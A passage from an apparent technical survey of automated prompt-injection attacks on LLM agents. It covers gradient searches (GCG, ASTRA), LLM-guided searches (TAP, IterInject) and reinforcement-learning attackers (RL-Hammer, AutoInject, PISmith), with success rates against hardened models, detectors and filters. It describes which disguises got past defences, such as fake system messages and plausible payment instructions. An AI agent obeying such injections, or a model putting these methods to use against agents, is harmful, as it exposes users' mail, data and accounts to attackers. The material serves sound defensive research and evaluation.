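The first term rewards progress towards the target output, the second rewards a natural next word, and w sets the balance. The balance also depends on the text so far. After "the", hundreds of words are about equally natural, so the first term determines the choice. Halfway through a long word there may be only one sensible ending, and the second term then outweighs the first. Zhu and colleagues obtained jailbreak strings with lower perplexity than typical harmless user prompts, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block ordinary users' prompts. When they instead added a perplexity penalty to GCG, they could get strings that were readable or effective, but not both.

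(Another attack with the same name evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm. Zhan and colleagues had trouble adapting it to agents, whose contexts are much longer than a typical jailbreak request.)

Each of these matched attacks succeeded in more than half of cases. Plain injections had succeeded against the undefended agents in 56% of cases with Vicuna and 9% with Llama. Most defences had lowered these rates, to 12% for the hardened Vicuna agent, for example. Zhan and colleagues also tested the two defences aimed specifically at optimised strings against the GCG strings they had tuned on the undefended agents.

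| Defence and string | Vicuna agent | Llama 3 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, string tuned without it | 24% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter, AutoDAN string | 76% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, string tuned without it | 53% | 8% |
| Paraphrasing, two-part string | 79% | 54% |

The paraphrasing figures for unadapted strings, 53% and 8%, are almost the same as the rates for plain injections with no defence. Apparently paraphrasing removed the benefit of the string but left the instruction intact. It therefore worked well against GCG strings but did almost nothing to stop the injections themselves. More generally, a string tuned for one defence usually did less well against the others.

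The Llama agent followed only 9 out of 100 plain injections without a defence, which left little room for improvement, so its low rates under the various defences mostly reflect the model. The rise to more than 50% is more informative, because it shows that resistance to plain injections gave little protection against optimised ones. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the figures do not show which defence is best, because the study did not measure the effect on ordinary tasks. Sandwiching looked strong on Vicuna partly because it made the agent produce more unusable output.

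The strings did less well in data thefts because the loss covered only the agent's first action, collecting the data. With Vicuna, they succeeded in 90% of direct-harm cases but 68% of thefts, averaged over the defences. Once the agent had collected the data, it sent them to the attacker 75% of the time. The rate at that stage was 81% for plain injections with no defence, so the optimised strings did not help there.

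A small test on AgentDojo produced lower figures. In 16 cases with the Llama agent, successes rose from 1 to 9 with no defence, from 1 to 7 with a warning in the prompt and from 0 to 5 with the prompted detector. Both defended agents therefore stayed below 50%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the longer context is responsible, since these prompts averaged 3,823 tokens, compared with 1,033 in InjecAgent. The main result may therefore hold less well for agents doing long tasks. Both models in the study are also small and old by current standards, and no agent had two defences at once.

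### Steering the attention of hardened models

The hardened agents in that study were each trained on a few hundred failed attacks. StruQ and SecAlign train models more thoroughly, and the SecAlign paper reported a success rate close to zero for GCG. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) suspected that the rate was low because the search was weak. The ordinary loss gave GCG so little guidance that random swaps did about as well, so they looked inside the model for a better loss.

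Their idea starts from a simple observation. If the injected instruction were the only text in the context, the model would follow it, because there would be nothing else to follow. A string that makes the model disregard everything else should have a similar effect. Language models have a mechanism that measures roughly this. Before producing the next token, each of the model's attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far, and the weights determine how much each token contributes to that head's output. If A_h[j] is the weight that head h gives to token j, the loss is

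L_attention(s) = Σ_h w_h · (1 − Σ_j A_h[j]),

where the inner sum runs over the tokens of the injected instruction. The loss is zero when every head that counts puts all its weight on the instruction.

A typical model has more than a thousand attention heads, and most of them have little influence on any particular output. To set the weights w_h, Pandya and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the target output responded to a small change in each head's attention, averaged over a set of sample texts. They dropped the least sensitive three-quarters. This worked better than weighting all heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

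The attack, called ASTRA, has two phases. The first runs the GCG procedure on the attention loss, and the second runs ordinary GCG starting from the resulting string. In the runs that Pandya and colleagues plot, the phases last 350 and 150 steps. For comparison, they ran ordinary GCG alone with the same total of 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and starting strings. The goal of both attacks was to make the model begin its answer with one fixed word, the test that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had used. Pandya and colleagues drew 50 of the test's 208 examples and dropped 10 that were too large for their hardware.

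| Optimised tokens before + after the instruction | Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, GCG | Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, ASTRA | Mistral 7B with SecAlign, GCG | Mistral 7B with SecAlign, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better than GCG in every comparison, by between 7.5 percentage points (three of 40 cases) and 42.5 points (17 cases). All the comparisons use the same 40 examples, so they do not independently confirm one another. ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of evaluations, because it has to extract and store the attention weights. With equal computing time, GCG would have had about 1,000 steps, and the gap might have been smaller.

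Plain GCG also did much better with longer strings. On Llama, it went from 5 successes to 13 when the attacker could add five tokens before the instruction. Pandya and colleagues attribute such gains to the larger budget and recommend testing defences at several string lengths. But the extra tokens also moved the string from one side of the instruction to both, which helped in Hofer and colleagues' tests even at a constant length. The two effects can't be separated for that first step in the table, though the later rows, which only lengthen the prefix, show further gains.

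StruQ was easier to break. GCG with a 20-token suffix succeeded on 28 of the 40 examples with Mistral and 23 with Llama. Pandya and colleagues tried ASTRA only on the examples where GCG had failed, and it succeeded on 10 of 12 with Mistral and 8 of 17 with Llama. Together, the two methods succeeded on 38 of the 40 examples with Mistral and 31 with Llama.

These results are for models and don't automatically carry over to agents. The attacker knew the entire prompt and had to elicit only one word, fixed in advance. Stealing Maria's mail would require a tool call, perhaps with content that the attacker can't know beforehand, and Pandya and colleagues leave such targets to future work. The memory needed for attention weights also grows with the square of the context length, which is a practical obstacle when an agent has a full inbox in its context.

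### Later searches and the same defences

Published success rates for plain GCG against SecAlign vary widely. SecAlign's developers reported about zero, and Pandya and colleagues found 12.5% on Llama 3 with the usual 20-token suffix. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a success score of 0.72 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the released Llama 3 model on the MMLU-PI benchmark. Its scores for StruQ were above 0.80 on two benchmarks. The tests used different tasks, so no single cause explains the spread.

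A GCG search can fail because of where it starts. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) replaced the row of exclamation marks with a string that had almost worked. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and the developer can save copies, or checkpoints, along the way. Yang and colleagues first ran GCG on an early checkpoint, which was still easy to attack, then used the successful string to start a search on the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a string that works on one is usually close to a string that works on the next.

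This raised success rates to as much as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ, again with a fixed output as the target. The strings had to work on the finished models, so the earlier searches had missed an existing weakness. Outsiders don't normally have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues propose the method mainly as an audit before release. They also found that an attacker with the weights of the original and hardened models can construct usable substitutes for the checkpoints by interpolating between the two.

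Other researchers have changed the search itself. Among the variants that *SoK* (2026) surveys, Faster-GCG marks strings it has already visited, and I-GCG can change several tokens in one step. AttnGCG adds an attention term to the ordinary loss. It directs the model's attention to the optimised string, rather than to the instruction as ASTRA does. Pandya and colleagues describe its improvement over GCG as marginal.

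*Claudini* (2026) automates the design of such variants. AI coding agents received a library of more than 30 published methods with their results, then repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and tried to improve on it. They developed the algorithms on the task of forcing three small models to output random sequences of ten tokens, which rules out shortcuts based on meaning. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger hardened model not used in its development. The best earlier method, with automatically tuned settings, reached 82%.

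Most of the improvement came from recombining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and the agents did much worse when they started with GCG alone. A developer can therefore build a stronger test than plain GCG without inventing a new kind of attack. However, the target was again a fixed word, so the 100% is not a success rate for an agent that has to complete a tool call.

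## Search guided by a language model

An attacker who sees only the agent's output has no gradient or loss to work with, but can have another language model draft an injection and repeatedly revise it based on what the agent did. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search of this kind, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), to jailbreak chat models. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to agents and compared it with GCG on the same tasks.

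### How TAP works

In TAP, an attacker model writes candidate texts, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. In each round of the original version, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving candidate, and the judge prunes the unpromising ones before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, and the candidates with the best-scoring answers go on to the next round. An older method, PAIR, follows a single line of revisions. When Mehrotra and colleagues limited TAP to one variation per round, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, TAP succeeded nearly as often as the full version but needed almost twice as many queries.

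In the agent version, each candidate goes into an email or file that the agent reads. The judge rates the agent's first response, including any tool calls, from 1 to 10 for how far the agent has moved towards the attacker's goal. A first step towards the goal, or a clear promise to carry it out, gets a high score, and a hesitant acknowledgement gets a middling one. These partial scores can guide the search even when no candidate fully succeeds. The attacker model receives the score and the agent's response, along with its own earlier attempts on that branch. Hofer and colleagues left out the first pruning step because it did not help with injections.

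Their TAP search starts from three branches, generates three variations of each surviving candidate, keeps at most eight candidates per level and stops after five levels. This produces roughly a hundred candidates, compared with 204,800 in one of their GCG runs. Each TAP candidate takes far more computation to test, though, because all three models have to generate text.

For a universal attack, the attacker model writes wrappers, which are text that goes before and after any instruction. The search keeps the wrappers with the best average score over 18 training cases.

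### Eighty task pairs

Hofer and colleagues took five user tasks and four attacker tasks from each of AgentDojo's four suites and combined them into 80 pairs. They ran four searches per pair, or four in total for a universal attack, and tested each resulting string six times. GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5-mini judged them. The agents had no added defences.

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 | Time per search |
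|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |

GPT-5's weights are private, so the GCG strings in the GPT-5 column came from searches on small open models. Those results show only that such strings did not transfer. In the Qwen column, which compares the two methods directly, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG and took much less time. The times do not account for the hardware on which OpenAI runs GPT-5.

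TAP's lead varied by task. TAP worked about 67% of the time on the Slack tasks, where the bare instruction worked about a quarter of the time. On the office tasks, where the bare instruction almost never worked, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

On GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of runs but broke 30% of the pairs (24 of 80) at least once. Hofer and colleagues describe this as success within four attempts, but four tries per pair at a 4.7% success rate could break at most 18.8% of pairs. The 30% figure therefore apparently counts all six tests of each of the four strings, or 24 tries per pair. Single-task TAP had almost the same success rate but broke only about 14% of pairs, so its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. An attacker who can send many emails would do better with the universal strings.

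### Gradients or GCG

These results are stronger evidence against GCG with this loss and budget than against gradients in general. Hofer and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution by replacing GCG's gradient-guided token swaps with random ones and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. The two suites contain only 40 pairs, so the gap may be due to chance, but the gradient clearly gave no large advantage. The random version still computed the true loss of every candidate and kept the best, so it needed the model's probabilities, which a text-only attacker doesn't have.

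*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, a jailbreak method that makes random changes to its best string and scores them with the model's output probabilities. Hofer and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a search can match gradient methods.

*Claudini* reports the opposite result. With equal computation on its random ten-token targets, GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 and RAILS 13.01, where lower is better. Better settings reduced GCG's loss to 3.26, and the best algorithms that the AI coding agents designed, which also use gradients, reached 1.85. The results may conflict because the tasks differ. A model has to reproduce a random target exactly, whereas many different replies can lead to a successful jailbreak or injection, so a random search has more ways to succeed at those.

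The choice of loss matters too, since the same gradient procedure did much better with Pandya and colleagues' attention loss than with the ordinary loss.

Another difference is that GCG could change only 30 tokens around a fixed instruction, while single-task TAP could see the conversation and rewrite the whole injection. Rewording the instruction can't fully explain the gap between the methods, because the gap was just as large in the universal setting, where both left the instruction fixed. But even there, TAP's wrapper could contain hundreds of characters of fluent text, enough to make an argument.

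### The attacker model and the judge

TAP's advantage depends on which model writes the injections. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 in that role, single-task ASR on Qwen fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, while universal ASR fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below that of universal GCG. With GPT-5 as the target, GPT-5-mini's universal ASR was 0.4%. Hofer and colleagues conclude that writing one text for many situations takes more skill than writing for a single case. The universal figures come from only four strings per setting, so one bad search could change them considerably, but the drop is large on both targets.

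Refusals also limit the search. Some attacker models declined to write injections, either returning nothing usable or putting a refusal where the injection should be. Some wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the agent not to trust it. Even in the final version of the experiment, empty or refusing outputs accounted for about 23% of outcomes with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 refused less often. A low ASR may therefore partly reflect the attacker model's safety training, which gives no protection against someone who uses a model without such training.

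The judge's success ratings were unreliable. Measured against AgentDojo's own check of the final state, the judge caught every successful attack on Qwen, but its precision was only 52.3%, so nearly half of the attacks it rated as successes had failed. Its accuracy of 53.1% implies that it rated about 98% of attacks as successes, so it hardly distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. On GPT-5, its precision was only 29.4%, but its accuracy was 85.9% because most attacks failed and the judge usually recognised this.

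The judge's instructions cause part of the problem. The judge reads only the agent's first response and gives high marks for apparent intent, but a small model often agrees to a task and then gets the tool call wrong. GCG has a similar weakness when it optimises a sentence of agreement. TAP also stops searching once the judge's score is high enough, so a false positive can end the search before it finds a working string. A better judge would probably raise TAP's success rate.

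### Noise, commands and plausible documents

GCG surrounds a plain instruction with incoherent word fragments and symbols, although an occasional fragment hints at the attacker's intended action. TAP writes coherent prose. Against Qwen, it mostly imitated a system message or an administrator's order, or marked a false end to the retrieved data. A generic text of this kind often worked on the first attempt, so some of TAP's lead on Qwen comes from GPT-5's ability to write a good first draft with little searching.

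GPT-5 usually ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task, or asked a clarifying question. The injections that worked on it fitted the situation. Some presented the attacker's action as a routine detail of the document the user asked about, such as payment instructions in a bill. Others presented it as a step required before the user's request could be completed.

A perplexity filter should therefore catch much of GCG's output but little of TAP's. A detector trained on fake system messages might catch the commands that worked on Qwen. The injections that worked on GPT-5 are harder to filter, because a genuine bill also contains payment instructions and a genuine website may require a login first. Hofer and colleagues did not test any filters, so these predictions are untested. Gradient-based search can also produce readable strings, as AutoDAN does.

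Shi and colleagues had already attacked Gemini agents with TAP and with a search for random tokens. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted the random-token search better than its predecessor, but its greater capability gave natural-language attacks such as TAP more to exploit. TAP was less successful against the smaller Flash-Lite model, which Google attributes to that model's limited capability rather than to better resistance.

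### Feedback on why an attempt failed

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker model a diagnosis of each attempt instead of a single score, which doesn't show what to change. Fixed rules label the result as successful, partially successful, detected or ignored, and add a short explanation. The attacker model then revises the text using the full history of attempts. The search starts from a bank of known disguises, tries the historically successful ones first and creates new ones from patterns in the failures.

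On 510 AgentDojo cases, IterInject had a higher attack success rate than the benchmark's own prompts on all four models tested. The rate rose from 32.9% to 47.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 11.6% to 17.5% on GLM-5.1. Chen and colleagues also compared IterInject with AgentVigil, an earlier search that applies generic rewrites. IterInject did better on three models and slightly worse on GLM-5.1.

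The comparison with the fixed prompts favours the search, because the search starts from those prompts and counts a case as a success if any attempt works. On DeepSeek, the original prompts had already succeeded in 168 of the 244 successful cases, and revision added the other 76. The result is closer to ASR@k than to the success rate of a single string.

An experiment on InjecAgent shows more clearly what the feedback contributes. Against Qwen3.5-27B, the bare instruction never caused direct harm. Revision alone raised the rate of direct harm to 18%, disguises alone to 24%, and the two together to 67%. Adding the full history increased that rate only a little, but it raised complete data thefts from 34% to 60%. A theft needs two successful tool calls, and the attacker model could see which one had failed.

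Most of the gain disappeared when Chen and colleagues switched on AgentDojo's optional defences for DeepSeek.

| Defence | Benchmark prompts | IterInject | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 47.8% | 14.9 points |
| Delimiters | 15.3% | 18.8% | 3.5 points |
| Repeating the user's request | 12.7% | 14.9% | 2.2 points |
| Detector | 3.3% | 4.1% | 0.8 points |
| Restricting the available tools | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 |

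Readable text alone was therefore not enough to get past a trained detector. The experiment seems to reuse texts from the undefended search. If so, it measures how well those texts transfer and doesn't show how well a search with the detector in place would do.

Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they ran on a MiniMax model with every tool call approved automatically. IterInject fully achieved five of nine goals, while the bare instruction achieved one. None of the five involved a lasting change to files. The automatic approvals removed a safeguard that many users would have.

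### Attention and the threshold for obeying

To study why revised injections work, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, on 90 AgentDojo cases. In layers 31 to 47, successful injections received more attention than failed ones, and revising an injection tended to increase the attention it received. The model was confident about its next token when it obeyed or ignored the injection, but much less certain when the injection partly succeeded. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model ignores injected text until the text's share of attention crosses a threshold, then switches to obeying it.

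Blocking attention to the injection in the middle layers (31 to 47) changed the outcome of 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when it was blocked in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. Strongly increasing attention in the middle layers changed the outcome of 15 of 32 failed attacks. These layers therefore have some influence, but attention there can't be the whole mechanism, because 19 of the 28 attacks still worked when it was blocked. The difference between 9 cases for the middle layers and 4 for the earlier ones is also small.

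ASTRA, the white-box attack of Pandya and colleagues, deliberately increases the model's attention to the injected instruction. IterInject's texts seem to have a similar effect, though the attack has no access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce attention to untrusted text while the agent runs. They did not measure how this would affect ordinary tasks, such as summarising an email, that require the agent to read such text.

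### From one round to fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, 11 of them indirect injections. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds but the defender did not, like an assistant that opens every email in a new session.

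| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The rate was still rising when the contests reached their 15-round limit. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives somewhat higher rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, also for 945 contests. These rates are not directly comparable with those on AgentDojo because the models had no working tools. An attack succeeded if the defender's written output broke a rule, for example by approving a paper it should have rejected.

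Some increase would occur even if the attacker learned nothing, because 15 independent tries at the first-round rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in about 5% of contests. A separate test isolated the effect of learning by giving attackers 15 attempts each, with or without access to their earlier attempts. Those with access won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In another test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each round, but in 17 when it remembered earlier rounds.

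The choice of attacker again made a large difference. Across the 945 main contests, Opus won 16.8% as attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Jain and colleagues note that attackers' refusals may hide weaknesses that a human would find. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times as many contests.

Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. With Opus as a live attacker, its wins across six scenarios fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. In two scenarios where the attacker invents an authority, its wins fell from 23 to zero. In a scenario where the attacker tries to extract another user's password, Opus won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

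## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP and IterInject start a new search for every case and leave the attacker model's weights fixed, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. The attacker model writes injections, a program records which ones the agent obeyed, and training makes the model more likely to write injections like those. Once trained, the model can write an injection for a new case in a single pass. Training needs only black-box access to the agent, as long as the attacker can tell whether the agent carried out the injected action.

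### Learning from a group of attempts

The main attackers of this kind build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first used to improve mathematical reasoning. For one case, such as Maria's mail summary and the goal of forwarding her inbox, the attacker model samples a group of K injections. The program puts each one into the stranger's email, runs the agent, and assigns a reward r of 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's action and 0 if it did not. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

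A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes the tokens of an injection more probable if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight injections succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The standard method also limits the size of each update and penalises the attacker model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

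If all eight injections fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about which wording is better. The same happens if all eight succeed. When a single attempt on a case succeeds with probability s, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If a group has 15 injections and one attempt in a thousand works, all 15 fail in 98.5% of groups, and only the other 1.5% are useful for training. If one attempt in ten worked, 79% of groups would be useful. Training is therefore slowest against the most resistant agents, and it may never get started.

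### A weak target beside a strong one

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, which avoids this problem by adding a second, easier target. The attacker model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that rewrites the attacker's instruction without seeing the user's task. Plain GRPO reached an attack success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed near zero against the hardened model Meta-SecAlign-8B.

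Training the attacker on the weak model first and then switching to the hardened one did not help, because by then the attacker had settled on wording that worked only on the weak model. Midway through training on the weak model, however, some of its injections did work on the hardened one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on both models from the start. An injection earns the full reward if both models obey it and part of the reward if only one does. A group of injections that all fail on the hardened model can then still have mixed rewards, if some of them work on the weak one.

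They also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, since even a small one lowered the final success rate. To earn any reward, an injection had to be enclosed in special markers. Without this rule, the model tended to produce very long, repetitive text.

| Target | Plain injection | Attacker trained on the weak model only | Attacker trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
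| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 13% | 77% |

For GPT-5, the training also included GPT-5-mini as a target. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but their results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are below 80%.

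These rates come from 100 cases in InjecAgent, the simplest of the three benchmarks. The full set of 510 cases apparently pairs each of the benchmark's 17 user tasks with each of its 30 direct-harm attacker tasks. Each attacker task would then have 17 cases, and 100 is not a multiple of 17, so at least some of the test goals must also have appeared in the training or validation data. The test therefore measures performance on new combinations of user task and attacker goal more than on new goals.

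On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the better of two fixed prompts. When Wen and colleagues gave the attacker's instructions to the agents as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Many of the attacks may therefore have failed because the agent could not do the task anyway.

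A trained attacker tends to use one approach for every goal, though training runs with different random seeds settle on different approaches, such as a polite request or a firm order. In some runs, the attacker learned a fixed wrapper that someone could reuse without the model. Wen and colleagues tried to increase variety by rewarding injections that differed from one another. The attacker raised its score by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant questions, but kept the same underlying approach.

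Its fluent text also got past some detectors. A perplexity filter caught none of the injections, and two fine-tuned detectors caught 16% and 17%. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a detector, caught 85%. A new attacker, trained with an added reward for getting past that detector, evaded all four and still succeeded against the undefended Llama model 97% of the time. The added reward serves the same purpose as the detector term in Zhan and colleagues' joint loss, but needs no gradients.

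### Comparing one failure with another

AutoInject finds a learning signal in the failures themselves. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write suffixes of up to 30 tokens to follow a fixed injection. A second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. Even when every suffix in a group fails, these estimates differ, so GRPO has something to work with. The total reward is

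R = 0.7 · attack success + 0.3 · user task completed + γ · comparison score.

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 once half the query budget has been used, so that real successes count for more as they become available. The comparison score is another model's estimate, and such estimates can be poor, as they were with TAP's judge.

The reward term for the user's task favours attacks that Maria would not notice, because she still gets her summary. It also requires information that a stranger sending an email rarely has. Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for a developer's own tests or for an attacker who practises on a copy of the agent.

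AutoInject trains separately on each pair of user task and attacker task, with at most 260 queries to the agent. Its attack success rate appears to count a pair as broken if any of those queries succeeded, so it isn't comparable with ASR@1. On the 949 pairs in AgentDojo, the rate was 58.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% with GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6% for the best fixed template.

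Part of this lead comes from having more attempts. Chen and colleagues also ran a search that made random changes to its best suffix, with the same reward and number of queries. It reached 45.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, almost as much as AutoInject, but only 34.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.8% on GPT-5-nano. Repeated attempts also make the user-task figures harder to interpret. GPT-5-nano's reported completion rate was 80.4% without an attack and 90.2% under attack, but the second figure counts a task as completed if any suitable attempt completed it, so the increase doesn't show that the suffixes made the agent more capable.

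An experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks separates the contributions of weight updates and comparison scores.

| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without comparison scores | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Sampling suffixes from an untrained model was nearly enough on the easy target. On GPT-5-nano, the full method did about twice as well as sampling, and neither component achieved much alone.

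AutoInject's advantage over TAP is less certain. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 42.5% for AutoInject and 36.6% for TAP. The TAP figure matches Hofer and colleagues' result with their weaker attacker model, GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5 writing the injections, TAP did slightly better than AutoInject, even though Hofer and colleagues used a stricter measure than one success within a query budget.

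Chen and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B on 32 of AgentDojo's hardest pairs. AutoInject broke seven of them (21.9%), while one of six fixed templates succeeded once and the other five never did. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 39%. They do not say outright whether they trained these suffixes against Meta-SecAlign, but they very probably did, because their appendix gives a training setting specific to that model and they report the result separately from their transfer tests. The result is therefore evidence that an attack tuned on a hardened model can break it, and shouldn't be counted as string transfer.

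### Keeping the attempts varied

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker directly on the strong target, without also training on a weak one. They found that plain GRPO fails for two connected reasons. When an injection works, the update reinforces its particular wording, and the attacker soon produces near copies of it. If those copies don't work on other cases, whole groups of attempts fail again and the search gets stuck. Even while the attempts remain varied, the many failures outweigh the few successes in the update.

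PISmith tracks the attacker's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls below a set level, PISmith adds a bonus for variety and makes that bonus up to ten times larger when successes are rare. It removes the bonus above that level because constant pressure towards variety would make the injections incoherent. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful injections by up to five. The multiplier is about 4.5 in a group of 15 with one success, and it returns to 1 once at least half the group succeeds.

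Yin and colleagues tested the two changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of question-answering, summarisation and other text tasks, none of which involved an agent. Plain GRPO had an average ASR@1 of 5%. Adding extra weight on successes raised this only to 9%, while adding the variety bonus alone raised it to 57% and adding both raised it to 87%. RL-Hammer reached 48% on the same tasks. These results make sense, since the extra weight helps only if the attacker keeps finding successes.

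PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer was smaller against agents on InjecAgent. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, ASR@1 was 99% for PISmith and 98% for RL-Hammer; on GPT-5-nano, it was 95% and 86%. For these tests, the researchers told every trained attacker to write a story in which the user's task had changed and now required the attacker's action. This shared advice doesn't explain the differences between the attackers, but it may have raised all their scores.

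The prompt for AgentDojo did not specify which story to use. Yin and colleagues trained on some of the office tasks and tested on the whole benchmark.

| Target on AgentDojo | Best fixed template | PISmith, ASR@1 | PISmith, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano, with added training tasks | 2% | 52% | 75% |

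Adding training tasks from AgentDyn's GitHub set doubled the success rate of PISmith's attacker on GPT-5-nano, so the earlier result was due more to narrow training than to the target's robustness. Even before this change, the attacker did better with one attempt per case than AutoInject did with up to 260, although PISmith's attacker is larger and writes the whole injection.

Training an attacker takes queries up front but reduces the number needed for each later attack. On the text tasks, PISmith used 15,000 queries for training and then ten per test case, while TAP averaged 48 per case. At those rates, TAP uses fewer queries in total when there are fewer than about 390 cases, but it succeeded far less often, with an average ASR@1 of 11%.

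### Working up through stronger targets

Variety and extra weight don't help if no attempt ever succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) reported this problem with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. PISmith and RL-Hammer both trained against these models on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, and both finished with an attack success rate of 0% on the full benchmark. RL-Hammer's weak target didn't help because nothing the attacker learned against it worked on the strong one.

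The solution was to train one attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, starting each stage with the weights from the previous one. Every stage used PISmith with the same tasks and prompt, and only the target changed.

| Training sequence | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
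| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

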